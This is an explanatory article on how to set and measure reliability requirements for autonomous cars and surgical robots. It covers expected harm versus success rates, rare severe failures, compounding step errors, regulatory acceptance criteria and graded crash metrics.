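# Reliability requirements for autonomous driving and robotic surgery: why average performance is not enough

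## What an average score leaves out

A reliability requirement limits how often and how badly a machine may fail before it counts as unfit for its job. For machines that can kill, the limit has to cover failures that almost never happen. A driverless car that finishes nearly every trip, or a surgical robot that finishes nearly every operation, may still be too dangerous to use because of the few it gets wrong. Anyone approving such a machine needs a way to describe rare harm, which the share of tasks completed does not provide.

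### Two machines at different stages

Driverless taxis are an ordinary commercial service in parts of the United States. Each car runs on an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated limits. Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* later reported 15 markets and more than 500,000 paid rides a week, and named Tesla, Zoox and Motional as growing competitors. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reported that the fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and,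 by Waymo's own comparison, had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers.

Surgery is much less automated than driving. The critical step in gallbladder removal, or cholecystectomy, is short. The surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct, a small tube that drains the gallbladder, and the cystic artery, which supplies it with blood. The main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut, runs close by, and a surgeon who mistakes it for the cystic duct can do lasting damage. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental robot that did the clipping and cutting without human help on all eight of its test gallbladders, all ex vivo, meaning outside the body. In hospitals, surgeons still control the operation, as Nordqvist found in September (*Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, 2026).

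"Robotic surgery" is a misleading name for most of what hospitals do with robots. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classifies the 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. Forty-two of them, or 86%, work under the surgeon's continuous control. The best known is da Vinci, whose instruments move only as the surgeon moves them. Four more can run preprogrammed actions within a single task. Only three can plan for the individual patient and carry out the plan under supervision. These three mill bone, take prostate biopsies and extract hair follicles.

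Some programmed steps are nonetheless routine. The review *Surgery 4.0* lists bone milling, laser eye surgery and stereotactic radiosurgery, which destroys a target in the head with focused radiation. In each, a clinician sets the plan and then watches the machine execute it. The review puts bone milling at level 4 of its scale, while Lee and colleagues put it at level 3 of theirs, so level numbers from different papers are not comparable. Knee surgery has gone furthest. MedTech Dive reported Monogram Technologies' claim that its robot had completed the first fully autonomous knee replacement with a saw on a living patient, in an Indian trial planned for 102 procedures. The FDA had cleared only the semi-autonomous version, in March 2025, and MedTech Dive gives late 2027 or early 2028 as the planned launch of the fully autonomous one. Bone suits this kind of work because it is rigid and keeps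 the shape it had on the scan, whereas a gallbladder slides, stretches and bleeds.

### Terms

A *hazard* is a state of the machine and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a car moving with a person beneath it or a pair of scissors around the wrong duct. *Severity* is how bad the harm is if it happens, from a scraped bumper to a death. *Exposure* is the amount of operation observed, in miles, hours or procedures, and the *failure rate* is the number of failures observed divided by the exposure. A *tail event* is an outcome that is very rare and very harmful. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all protective measures, and it is never zero when driving in traffic or performing surgery.

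The choice of exposure unit can change a result considerably. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, cites state data showing 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, with nearly half of the miles driven without a passenger. An empty car cannot injure a passenger, so the number of passenger injuries per mile driven will be little more than half the number per mile with a passenger aboard.

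### How often people fail

Both machines are usually judged against the human record. NHTSA, the US federal road-safety regulator, estimates in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025. That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or one in about 91 million miles. At that rate, driving 10,000 miles a year would lead to one death about every 9,000 years.

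The death rate is still falling, and it depends on who counts. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports NHTSA's rate for the first half of 2026 as 1.02, while the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the same period. NHTSA's database includes a death only if it follows within 30 days of a crash on a public road, and a different counting rule will produce a different rate. The two rates differ by about 10%, so a claim that a car is 10% safer than human drivers means little without a stated baseline.

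Surgeons in the United States remove about 750,000 gallbladders a year, according to *Management of multicausal iatrogenic bile duct injuries with biliary fistula*, which also reports a death rate of up to 8.8% among patients with a biliary injury. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a review of keyhole gallbladder removal, reports major bile duct injury in 0.1% of planned operations and 0.3% of emergencies. Older patients in hospital fare worse, and Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues (2025) studied 737,908 inpatients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, in *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*. Serious complications of any kind followed about 10.6% of their operations, and a bile duct injury that needed surgical reconstruction followed 0.23% of the keyhole operations that surgeons did without a robot.

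Human surgeons cause a major duct injury in roughly one of every thousand planned operations. A robot that got 99% of its operations right might be ten times worse, or it might be better, depending on how many of its failures were major duct injuries.

### Success rate and expected harm

Average performance, in the sense that most test results use, is the share of tasks completed. Expected harm is a different quantity. To find it, list the possible outcomes, multiply the probability of each by its severity, and add up:

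expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

Two imaginary surgical robots each succeed in 990 of 1,000 operations. All ten of robot A's failures are dropped clips, which delay the operation by a few minutes. Nine of robot B's failures are dropped clips, and the tenth is a severed bile duct. If a dropped clip counts as 1 unit of harm and a severed duct as 1,000, robot A causes an average of 0.01 units of harm per operation and robot B about 1.01, roughly a hundred times as much at the same success rate. These weights are invented, and any real choice of weights is a value judgement. With the same weights, a third robot that dropped a clip in 30 of 1,000 operations would have a lower success rate, 97%, but robot B would cause about 34 times as much harm.

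So expected harm, though also an average, does include the tail, which accounts for nearly all of robot B's expected harm. But a small trial is unlikely to estimate it accurately. Suppose a hospital tries robot B on 100 patients. The chance that none of them suffers a severed duct is 0.999^100, or about 90%, so in about nine trials in ten robot B would look as harmless as robot A. In most of the remaining trials, the hospital would see one severed duct and estimate the rate at ten times its true value.

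Expected harm is even harder to estimate for driving. At the human rate of one death in 91 million miles, about 99 in every 100 test drives of a million miles each would involve no deaths, and an engineer who used only those drives would estimate the risk of death as zero. Expected harm also treats one death as equal to a large enough number of scratches. Some analysts therefore add measures that cover only the worst outcomes, such as conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over a stated fraction of outcomes, counted from the worst.

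### Where averages mislead

A success rate counts a scratch and a death equally, as one failure each. Composite scores, which doctors use to summarize an operation's results, can have the same fault. Mullens and colleagues compared keyhole surgery by hand with robot-assisted surgery. Their study is very good evidence about scores but not about autonomous robots, because a surgeon moves the robot's instruments. Their composite combined complications, serious complications, reoperations and readmissions over 90 days. Robot-assisted patients did only 9% worse on this measure, although severe bile duct injury was three times as common among them.

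Averages also blend easy conditions with hard ones. Mullens and colleagues split their patients into three equal groups by predicted risk, with these results:

| Patients | Serious complications, robot-assisted | Serious complications, by hand | Severe duct injury, robot-assisted | Severe duct injury, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.31% | 0.80% | 0.47% | 0.15% |
| Medium risk | 1.80% | 2.32% | 0.66% | 0.21% |
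| High risk | 27.65% | 28.89% | 1.03% | 0.33% |
| All | 12.30% | 10.56% | 0.72% | 0.23% |

Serious complications were more common with the robot overall but slightly less common in each of the three risk groups. This can happen only if the robot-assisted patients included a larger share of high-risk people, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. A reader who saw only the bottom row would blame the robot for a difference caused by the mix of patients. That mix does not explain the ratio of duct injuries, which stays near three in every row. The paper suggests surgeons still learning the robot as a possible explanation. Among low-risk robot patients, severe duct injuries outnumber serious complications. The study defined "serious" by an unusually long hospital stay and counted these complications for 90 days, but it searched for duct repairs over a whole year, so a patient could have a severe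 duct injury without being counted as having a serious complication.

The same blending affects road figures. NHTSA's state estimates for 2025 run from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. A taxi fleet that matched the national rate of 1.10 would be nearly twice as deadly as ordinary traffic in Massachusetts, at 0.57, but clearly safer than traffic in New Mexico. Developers limit the problem by stating an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work, but conditions also vary within that domain. In November 2026 California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in all its markets, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). Three of its cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and the department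 called the repeated entries into active work zones, with workers and machinery present, an immediate threat to public safety. Roadworks probably make up a tiny part of 271 million miles, so a fleet could do badly in all of them and its overall crash rate would barely change.

An average score also leaves out who gets hurt. US road deaths fell by 6.7% in 2025, but deaths among cyclists rose by 4%, to 1,148, as Potter noted. In the surgical data, low-risk patients who had the robot-assisted operation suffered severe duct injuries more often (0.47%) than high-risk patients whose surgeons worked by hand (0.33%). Driverless taxis endanger many people who never chose to ride in them, and when a taxi drives without a passenger, everyone it could injure is outside it.

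### Seventeen steps

Small error rates compound when a job has many parts. The gallbladder procedure that the Johns Hopkins team automated has 17 tasks, including grasping, placing clips and cutting, according to The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025). As an illustration, if a robot got each task right 99.9% of the time and one failure did not make another more likely, all 17 tasks would succeed in 98.3% of operations (0.999^17). About one operation in 59 would then contain a failed task. Across 750,000 operations a year, that would be more than 12,000 patients.

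If each step succeeds 99% of the time, only 84% of operations would succeed at every step. For 99.9% of operations to do so, each step could fail no more than about once in 17,000 attempts.

The assumption that steps fail independently is probably false, since an inflamed or oddly shaped gallbladder makes several steps harder at once. If the failures always fell in the same operations, only one operation in 1,000 would contain any, but it would contain 17. If no operation contained more than one failure, 17 in 1,000 would contain one, which is almost exactly the one in 59 above. The simple multiplication is therefore close to the worst case for how many operations have at least one failure, but it doesn't measure how badly those operations go wrong.

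A failed step does not always lead to catastrophe, because the robot or a person may notice and correct it. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the team designed for this by accepting that a learning robot will make small mistakes and training it to recover from them. They deliberately put the robot in bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and recorded a human operator getting out of them. In one video, the clip applier reaches around both tubes instead of one, and the robot corrects its aim.

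If the robot catches and repairs 90% of its failed steps in time, about one operation in 590 still has an unrepaired failure. At 99%, the rate falls to about one in 5,900. On the pessimistic assumption that every unrepaired failure injures the bile duct, the robot would have to catch and repair about 94% of its failed steps to match the human rate of one major injury in 1,000 planned operations.

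The value of error detection depends on which errors the system catches. In surgery, a missed grasp wastes a few seconds and a badly placed clip leaves time for a second look, but a cut can't be undone. On the road, a car that brakes late for a parked van may still stop in time, but a car that hits a pedestrian and then moves off with the person underneath makes the injury worse. Detection can also fail for the same reason as the step it is meant to check. A robot that has mistaken the bile duct for the cystic duct may place both clips neatly, register no error, and cut the wrong duct.

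## Setting the failure rate that would be acceptable

An acceptance criterion is a condition, set in advance, that the evidence about a machine must meet before the machine is released. It can't require a failure rate of zero, because some risk always remains. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) describes the engineer's notion of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide which risks are unacceptable. Waymo (2025) says the driverless-car industry has no consensus on how a company should show that its cars are ready.

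### Four choices

Setting an acceptable failure rate starts with choosing which humans to compare the machine with. A self-driving car could be required to match the average driver, a sober and attentive driver, or the best drivers on the road. The average is the easiest to measure and the least demanding, since it includes people who drive drunk or look at their phones. The gallbladder robot might be compared with surgeons in general or with those who do the operation every week.

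Deaths, serious injuries and minor damage need separate targets, because a single crash rate counts a scrape the same as a death.

The unit of exposure should match the service people want. Taxi passengers want to cover a distance, so deaths per mile make sense for taxis. Surgical injuries should be counted per operation, because a rate per hour would make a slow robot look safer than it is. A robot that took twice as long as a surgeon and injured the same share of patients would have half the surgeon's injury rate per hour.

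The last step is to set the margin, the factor by which the machine must beat the human rate. The margin has to absorb errors in both the machine's rate and the human rate, and the human rate alone can be badly wrong for the conditions in question. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives an example from Pennsylvania, where the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest.

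For the gallbladder robot, the acceptable failure rate might be half the rate of major bile duct injury per operation among surgeons doing planned keyhole operations. The human rate is about 0.1%, so the robot would be allowed at most one injury in 2,000 operations.

### Comparisons with people

Positive risk balance requires a system to cause less total harm than the humans it replaces, but does not specify how much less. The idea comes from an ethics commission of the German transport ministry, which wrote in 2017 that licensing automated cars is justified only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving. According to Koopman and Widen, the German car industry has used the criterion as its main guide ever since.

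Britain chose a stricter comparison. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that will make automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. These principles are still in draft. The Department for Transport published ten of them in June 2026 in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation's closing date was 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final statement of principles to go before Parliament in 2027, subject to the outcome of the consultation.

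The draft sets the standard at the lowest level the Act permits, equivalence to a careful and competent driver, and gives no number. The department considered a numerical target, such as a stated percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it because British deployments will be too small in the short to medium term to produce statistically significant results, and casualty figures arrive only after a car is authorised. The draft instead describes behaviour that examiners can test before release, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic law. The department assumes that cars which behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers, but the consultation contains no data linking such behaviour to safety.

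"Careful and competent" is also vague, and people in the department's public workshops called it ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete benchmark for lane-keeping systems, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. The vagueness will matter outside Britain too, because the draft UN regulation on automated driving, No. 185, uses nearly the same words.

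The comparison is more exact with a model driver, such as Waymo's NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which represents a sober person who is always looking at the danger. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes a test in which Waymo compares its software with such a benchmark in conflicts that other road users start. Waymo scores whether a collision follows and how likely it is to injure someone, and the software must reach a minimum score in each group of scenarios. Real drivers are sometimes inattentive, so this benchmark is harder to match than the average driver. But the test covers only responses to other people's actions, so a car could pass it and still cause crashes by its own errors. The test is one of twelve criteria that Waymo applies before a release, and the paper doesn't publish thresholds for any of them.

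### Criteria based on what could still be reduced

US and EU regulators use "absence of unreasonable risk" as their criterion, which is also how ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, defines safety. Applying it requires a rule for which risks are unreasonable. Under EU regulation, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully. As adopted, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) also gave an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, though a manufacturer may justify another method.

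Germany's rules are less consistent. Nolte and colleagues found one clause that forbids any danger to life, another that permits the general risk typical of local traffic, and a third that requires evidence that the car is safer than human drivers. A car exactly as safe as local drivers would satisfy only the second.

American regulators mostly apply the criterion of "absence of unreasonable risk" to single features. Tesla had to recall cars that did not fully stop at stop signs, regardless of the cars' overall crash rate. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) concludes that the criterion means "not dangerous enough to be recalled", which he considers too low a bar.

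People also disagree about who should set the acceptable failure rate. In comments on draft EU rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) argued that regulators should set it and manufacturers should have to show that they meet it.

British safety law has long used another test, that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next measure is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, adds outer limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Ordinary American driving is close to the upper limit. At 10,000 miles a year, there is about one death for every 9,000 years of driving, though the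 person killed is not always the driver. Under ALARP, a car ten times safer than a human driver would still fail if its maker knew of a defect that was cheap to fix and did not fix it.

Medical device manufacturers follow ISO 14971, which sets no acceptable level of risk. Each manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and reduces the risks, preferably by changing the design and only as a last resort by adding warnings. If a risk still exceeds the criteria and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may argue that the medical benefit outweighs it. Finally, the manufacturer must judge all the remaining risks together. MEDTEQ's blog post *The risk benefit misdirection* argues that manufacturers can easily skip to the benefit argument because the standard requires no record of why further reduction was not practicable.

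The benefit argument would be fairly weak for a gallbladder robot. A surgeon can also remove a diseased gallbladder, so only what the robot adds can offset an extra risk. It might, for example, operate where no surgeon is available. Benefit-risk judgements are still easier to defend in medicine than in traffic, because the patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit and, unlike a pedestrian near an autonomous taxi, can refuse the risk.

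### What the engineering targets cover

Engineers in other fields have worked with numerical targets for decades.

| Source | Level | Target per hour | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Dangerous hardware failures of one safety function in continuous or frequent use |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | As above |
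| IEC 61508 | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | As above |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | As above |
| ISO 26262, for road vehicles | ASIL D, its highest | Below 10⁻⁸ | Random hardware faults that violate one safety goal |
| US and European guidance for large aircraft | Catastrophic | Below 10⁻⁹ | One system failure condition that would normally destroy the aircraft, per flight hour |

SIL stands for safety integrity level, and ASIL for automotive safety integrity level. A safety goal is a requirement such as "the car must not brake without reason". A random hardware fault is a physical breakdown at an unpredictable time, such as a cracked solder joint or a failed memory cell. Engineers can use tests and field data on the parts to estimate how often such faults occur.

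The 10⁻⁸ figure covers hardware failures, so it leaves out cases where every camera and chip works but the software mistakes a pedestrian for a plastic bag. For ordinary programming errors, ISO 26262 prescribes how engineers develop and check the software but sets no target rate. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as built but are not good enough for the road, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI components. Even regulators confuse these kinds of failure. Nolte and colleagues found that the German rules accept compliance with ISO 26262 as justification for a car that leaves less than three seconds to a possible collision at a junction, although that gap is a matter of driving behaviour.

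So a developer who says that a car "meets 10⁻⁸" has said very little about whether it drives well.

The aviation figure shows how engineers derive such a target. Regulators began with a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of those accidents to aircraft system failures, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

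### From a death rate to a budget for each hazard

To compare a road death rate with these targets, multiply deaths per mile by miles per hour. Take 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the US rate for 2025, and an average speed of 30 mph:

(1.2 ÷ 100,000,000) × 30 = 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

At an average speed of 30 mph, the American road death rate is 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one death in about 2.8 million hours. At 60 mph, the same rate per mile gives 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ per hour is 3.6 times stricter than the American rate at 30 mph. The ISO 26262 figure of 10⁻⁸ per hour is 36 times lower than that American rate, but it covers hardware faults, many of which kill nobody, while the road figure covers deaths from every cause.

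If a developer wants its taxis to be four times as safe as the American average, the most it can accept is 9 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, or 0.3 per 100 million miles. The developer then divides this rate among the ways the car could kill someone. The shares below are invented.

| Hazard | Share | Deaths per hour | Miles per death at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to avoid a pedestrian or cyclist | 30% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 billion |
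| Colliding with another vehicle | 30% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 billion |
| Entering roadworks or an emergency scene | 10% | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.3 billion |
| Hardware faults | 10% | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.3 billion |
| Moving with a person beneath the car | 5% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.7 billion |
| Reserve for hazards nobody has thought of | 15% | 1.35 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 billion |

Few hazards kill every time they occur, so a hazard can be allowed to occur more often than the deaths it causes. Its permitted rate is the death budget divided by the chance that the hazard leads to a death. If the car's failure to notice a pedestrian in its path kills someone one time in 100, the car may fail in this way 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, or about once in 11 million miles. This rate is much easier to measure than one death in 1.1 billion miles, but it depends on the one-in-100 estimate. If the true chance is one in 20, a car that fails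 at the permitted rate will kill five times as many people as the budget allows.

The same calculation applies to hardware. Five safety goals, each at the ISO 26262 limit of 10⁻⁸ violations per hour, allow 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour in total. That exceeds the hardware share of 9 × 10⁻⁹ if every violation kills someone, but fits within it if one in ten does. A single cause can count against several lines of the budget, as when a dirty sensor hides both pedestrians and roadworks. The developer has to assign such a cause to one line and count all its victims there.

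The surgical target of one major duct injury in 2,000 operations, or five in 10,000, can be split by cause too. For every 10,000 operations, a developer might allow three injuries from mistaking the bile duct for the cystic duct and one from tearing or burning it, and keep one in reserve. If an independent check caught 90% of mistaken ducts before the cut, the robot could make that mistake in 3 of every 1,000 operations. But a surgeon who prepares the ducts before the robot takes over can also injure them, and those injuries have to count toward the same total.

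### Is slightly better than human good enough?

The size of the margin is the subject of a long dispute. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND, compares a policy of selling driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with a policy of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The case for early release rests on these premises:

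1. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States.
2. A car that is 10% safer prevents some of those deaths on the miles it takes over.
3. Cars improve faster when more of them are on the road.
4. The better policy is the one with fewer total deaths over time.

Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different rates of adoption and improvement. Over the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios. In one, the cars go on sale in 2020 at 10% safer, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, they go on sale in 2040, already nearly perfect, and save 580,000. (Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, when the report came out. RAND disclosed this and said that he had no influence on it.)

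Very little of that gain comes from the first 10% improvement in safety. If cars that were 10% safer drove 1% of American miles, they would prevent about 37 of some 37,000 deaths a year. Most of the half-million difference comes from having much safer cars on the road years earlier, so the argument depends heavily on early sales speeding up improvement. This was plausible in 2017, when developers had small test fleets with people behind the wheel. If Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes is roughly right, developers can get far past 10% by expanding a taxi service city by city, without selling the public cars that are barely safer. A defender of early release can answer that Waymo's cars also learned on public roads, and that a slower expansion would have led to more deaths.

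Koopman and Widen object to the second premise because nobody can show a 10% reduction in deaths when the cars first go on sale. They also argue that such a reduction might not be due to the automated driver. A new robotaxi has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, and this could account for the whole improvement even if the automated driver were more dangerous than a person driving the same car.

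Their larger objection is to the fourth premise, that total deaths decide the matter. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people over a given distance, 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, and automated cars would kill 60 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Ten fewer people would die, but the risk to pedestrians would rise by half.

A large enough fall in total deaths would rule out this problem. If the total fell below 20, pedestrian deaths could not have risen. The fall must be larger to protect smaller groups. Cyclists made up about 3% of US road deaths in 2025, so only a fall of about 97% in the total would guarantee that they were no worse off. For any smaller improvement, the developer has to count each group's deaths separately. The British draft principles take this approach, stating that cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

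Koopman and Widen also want automated cars to meet the legal standard for individual drivers. In court, an excellent record doesn't excuse a driver who runs a red light and kills someone. They write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90% but causes every remaining one by rolling through stop signs. The company could prevent those remaining deaths by making the cars stop.

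In this last case, fixing the stop-sign defect would also lower total deaths, so anyone who cares about the total should want it fixed. The two sides disagree only about whether the fleet should keep driving while engineers work on the repair. If human drivers would replace the fleet, grounding it would cause more deaths. A regulator might still ground it to give companies a reason to find such defects before release, which could save more lives later. Nobody in this dispute has measured that effect.

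The objection about pedestrians is harder to answer, because a rule against shifting risk can cost lives overall. Koopman and Widen admit that such a rule arguably limits the technology's safety benefit. They also accept that a positive risk balance is necessary, so they and RAND agree that a car worse than human drivers should not normally go on sale. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

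Favarò and colleagues argue that evaluators need not choose between overall statistics and judgements of single events, and Waymo's criteria include separate assessments of traffic rules, vulnerable road users and high-severity events. That is sensible, but without published thresholds an outsider can't tell how far a good overall rate is allowed to offset a bad result on one of these assessments. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes that a car that fails a prescriptive test should fail outright, and that evaluators should weigh the likelihood and severity of its other failures only if it passes. The drawback is that a badly chosen rule could keep a safer car off the road.

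### How much safer the public wants machines to be

People seem to want driverless cars to be more than 10% safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen cite a survey by Liu, Yang and Xu, *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), which found that a driverless car four to five times as safe as a human driver might be tolerable, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

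These demands differ greatly in practice. Waymo's 2026 pace of about 50 million miles a quarter comes to about 200 million miles a year. Human drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths over that distance, at a rate of 1.2 per 100 million miles. A fleet 10% safer would cause about 2.2. One four times as safe would cause a death roughly every 20 months, and one a hundred times as safe about every 42 years.

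British evidence suggests a more modest demand. When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one. Participants in six public workshops moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. A survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that a higher standard could significantly increase support, even though safety was not a priority for many respondents (*Automated vehicles*).

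None of this settles how large the margin should be. People in the workshops tended to describe good driving by behaviour and seldom by statistics, so survey respondents who are asked for an acceptable death rate may never have considered the question. What people do is also evidence, and passengers now pay for Waymo rides in large numbers. But those passengers chose to get in, and their choice does not show what cyclists and pedestrians on the same streets would accept.

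## Choosing measures that register rare, severe harm

A failure rate means little without a definition of failure. Deaths and severed bile ducts matter most but are too rare to track weekly. Hard braking and dropped surgical clips are common enough to track weekly, but a machine can have fewer of these without becoming less likely to kill someone. Each measure can mislead in a different way, so a developer needs several.

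### Rates graded by severity

A developer can calculate a separate crash rate for each level of harm. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on the first three outcomes below and plans to compare deaths as well.

| Outcome | What it counts | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury reported | Crashes in which someone reports an injury, however slight | Common enough to show a change early | Mostly minor injuries, and people don't report all of them |
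| Airbag deployment | Crashes in which an airbag fires in any vehicle | Requires no judgement about injuries | A car can hit a pedestrian without firing an airbag |
| Serious injury or worse | Crashes in which police record an incapacitating injury or a death | Close to the harm that matters most | Rare, and depends on police judgement |
| Death | Crashes that kill someone | Hard to dispute | Too rare for Waymo to have a statistically significant result |

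In the areas where Waymo operates, human-driven cars have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or a death. A fleet with the same mix of crashes would have to drive about 18 times as far to record as many severe crashes as injury crashes. Part of that gap arises because Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to police, but makes no such correction for serious injuries.

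Minor injuries dominate any count of all injuries. Companies have reported 218 injury crashes involving automated vehicles to NHTSA since 2021, of which 183 were minor and seven serious, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Twice as many serious crashes would have raised the total by only 3%.

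Counting crashes with "serious injury or worse" keeps deaths from being left out. Suppose two fleets drive the same distance. Fleet A has 20 crashes in which the worst outcome is a serious injury and 2 fatal crashes, while fleet B has 5 serious-injury crashes and 17 fatal ones. If an analyst counts only the serious-injury crashes, fleet B looks four times as safe, because its fatal crashes are excluded. Counting "serious injury or worse" gives 22 for each fleet. Waymo includes deaths in the category for this reason. But the combined count still hides that fleet B has more than eight times as many fatal crashes, so deaths should also be reported separately, even while there are too few to prove anything.

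Waymo grades each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car. A company that counted only injuries to its own passengers could improve its score by building a heavier car, which would be more dangerous to people outside it.

The way a company expresses its crash rate can also make its safety record look better than it is. Waymo's page repeats an example from a checklist of good research practice. One system drives 1 million miles per crash against a human benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles per crash, but the first system has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

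A crash rate also depends on whether the analyst counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, the rate is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A fleet operator counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the comparable human figure is crashed vehicles per mile. In the United States in 2022, there were 3.3 crashed vehicles and 1.9 crashes per million miles. An analyst who used 1.9 as the benchmark would overstate the fleet's crash rate relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.7.

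### Miles between disengagements

From 2014, California required companies testing automated cars to report disengagements, in which the test driver takes over because the technology has failed or the situation looks unsafe. Test miles per disengagement is a poor measure of safety, even though it looks like a reliability figure, because it counts takeovers regardless of what would have happened without them.

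A car that disengages less often can still be more dangerous. Suppose car A disengages once every 1,000 miles, usually because it has stopped behind a parked van, and one takeover in 1,000 prevents a crash. Car B disengages once every 10,000 miles, but one takeover in ten prevents a crash. Without a test driver, car A would crash about once in a million miles and car B about once in 100,000, or ten times as often.

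The figure is also easy to manipulate. A company can test on quiet roads or tell its drivers to wait longer before intervening, and waiting longer makes testing more dangerous. The reports also left out cars operating under a deployment permit, which a commercial driverless service needs. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

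Engineers can learn more from a takeover by simulating what the car would have done without it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) counts both simulated and actual collisions and sorts them by expected injury, from S0 (no injury expected) to S3 (possible critical injuries). Of the eight events in class S1 that were severe enough to deploy an airbag, five occurred only in simulation. There were no events in S2 or S3. The count depends on the simulator, including its assumptions about how the other driver would have reacted.

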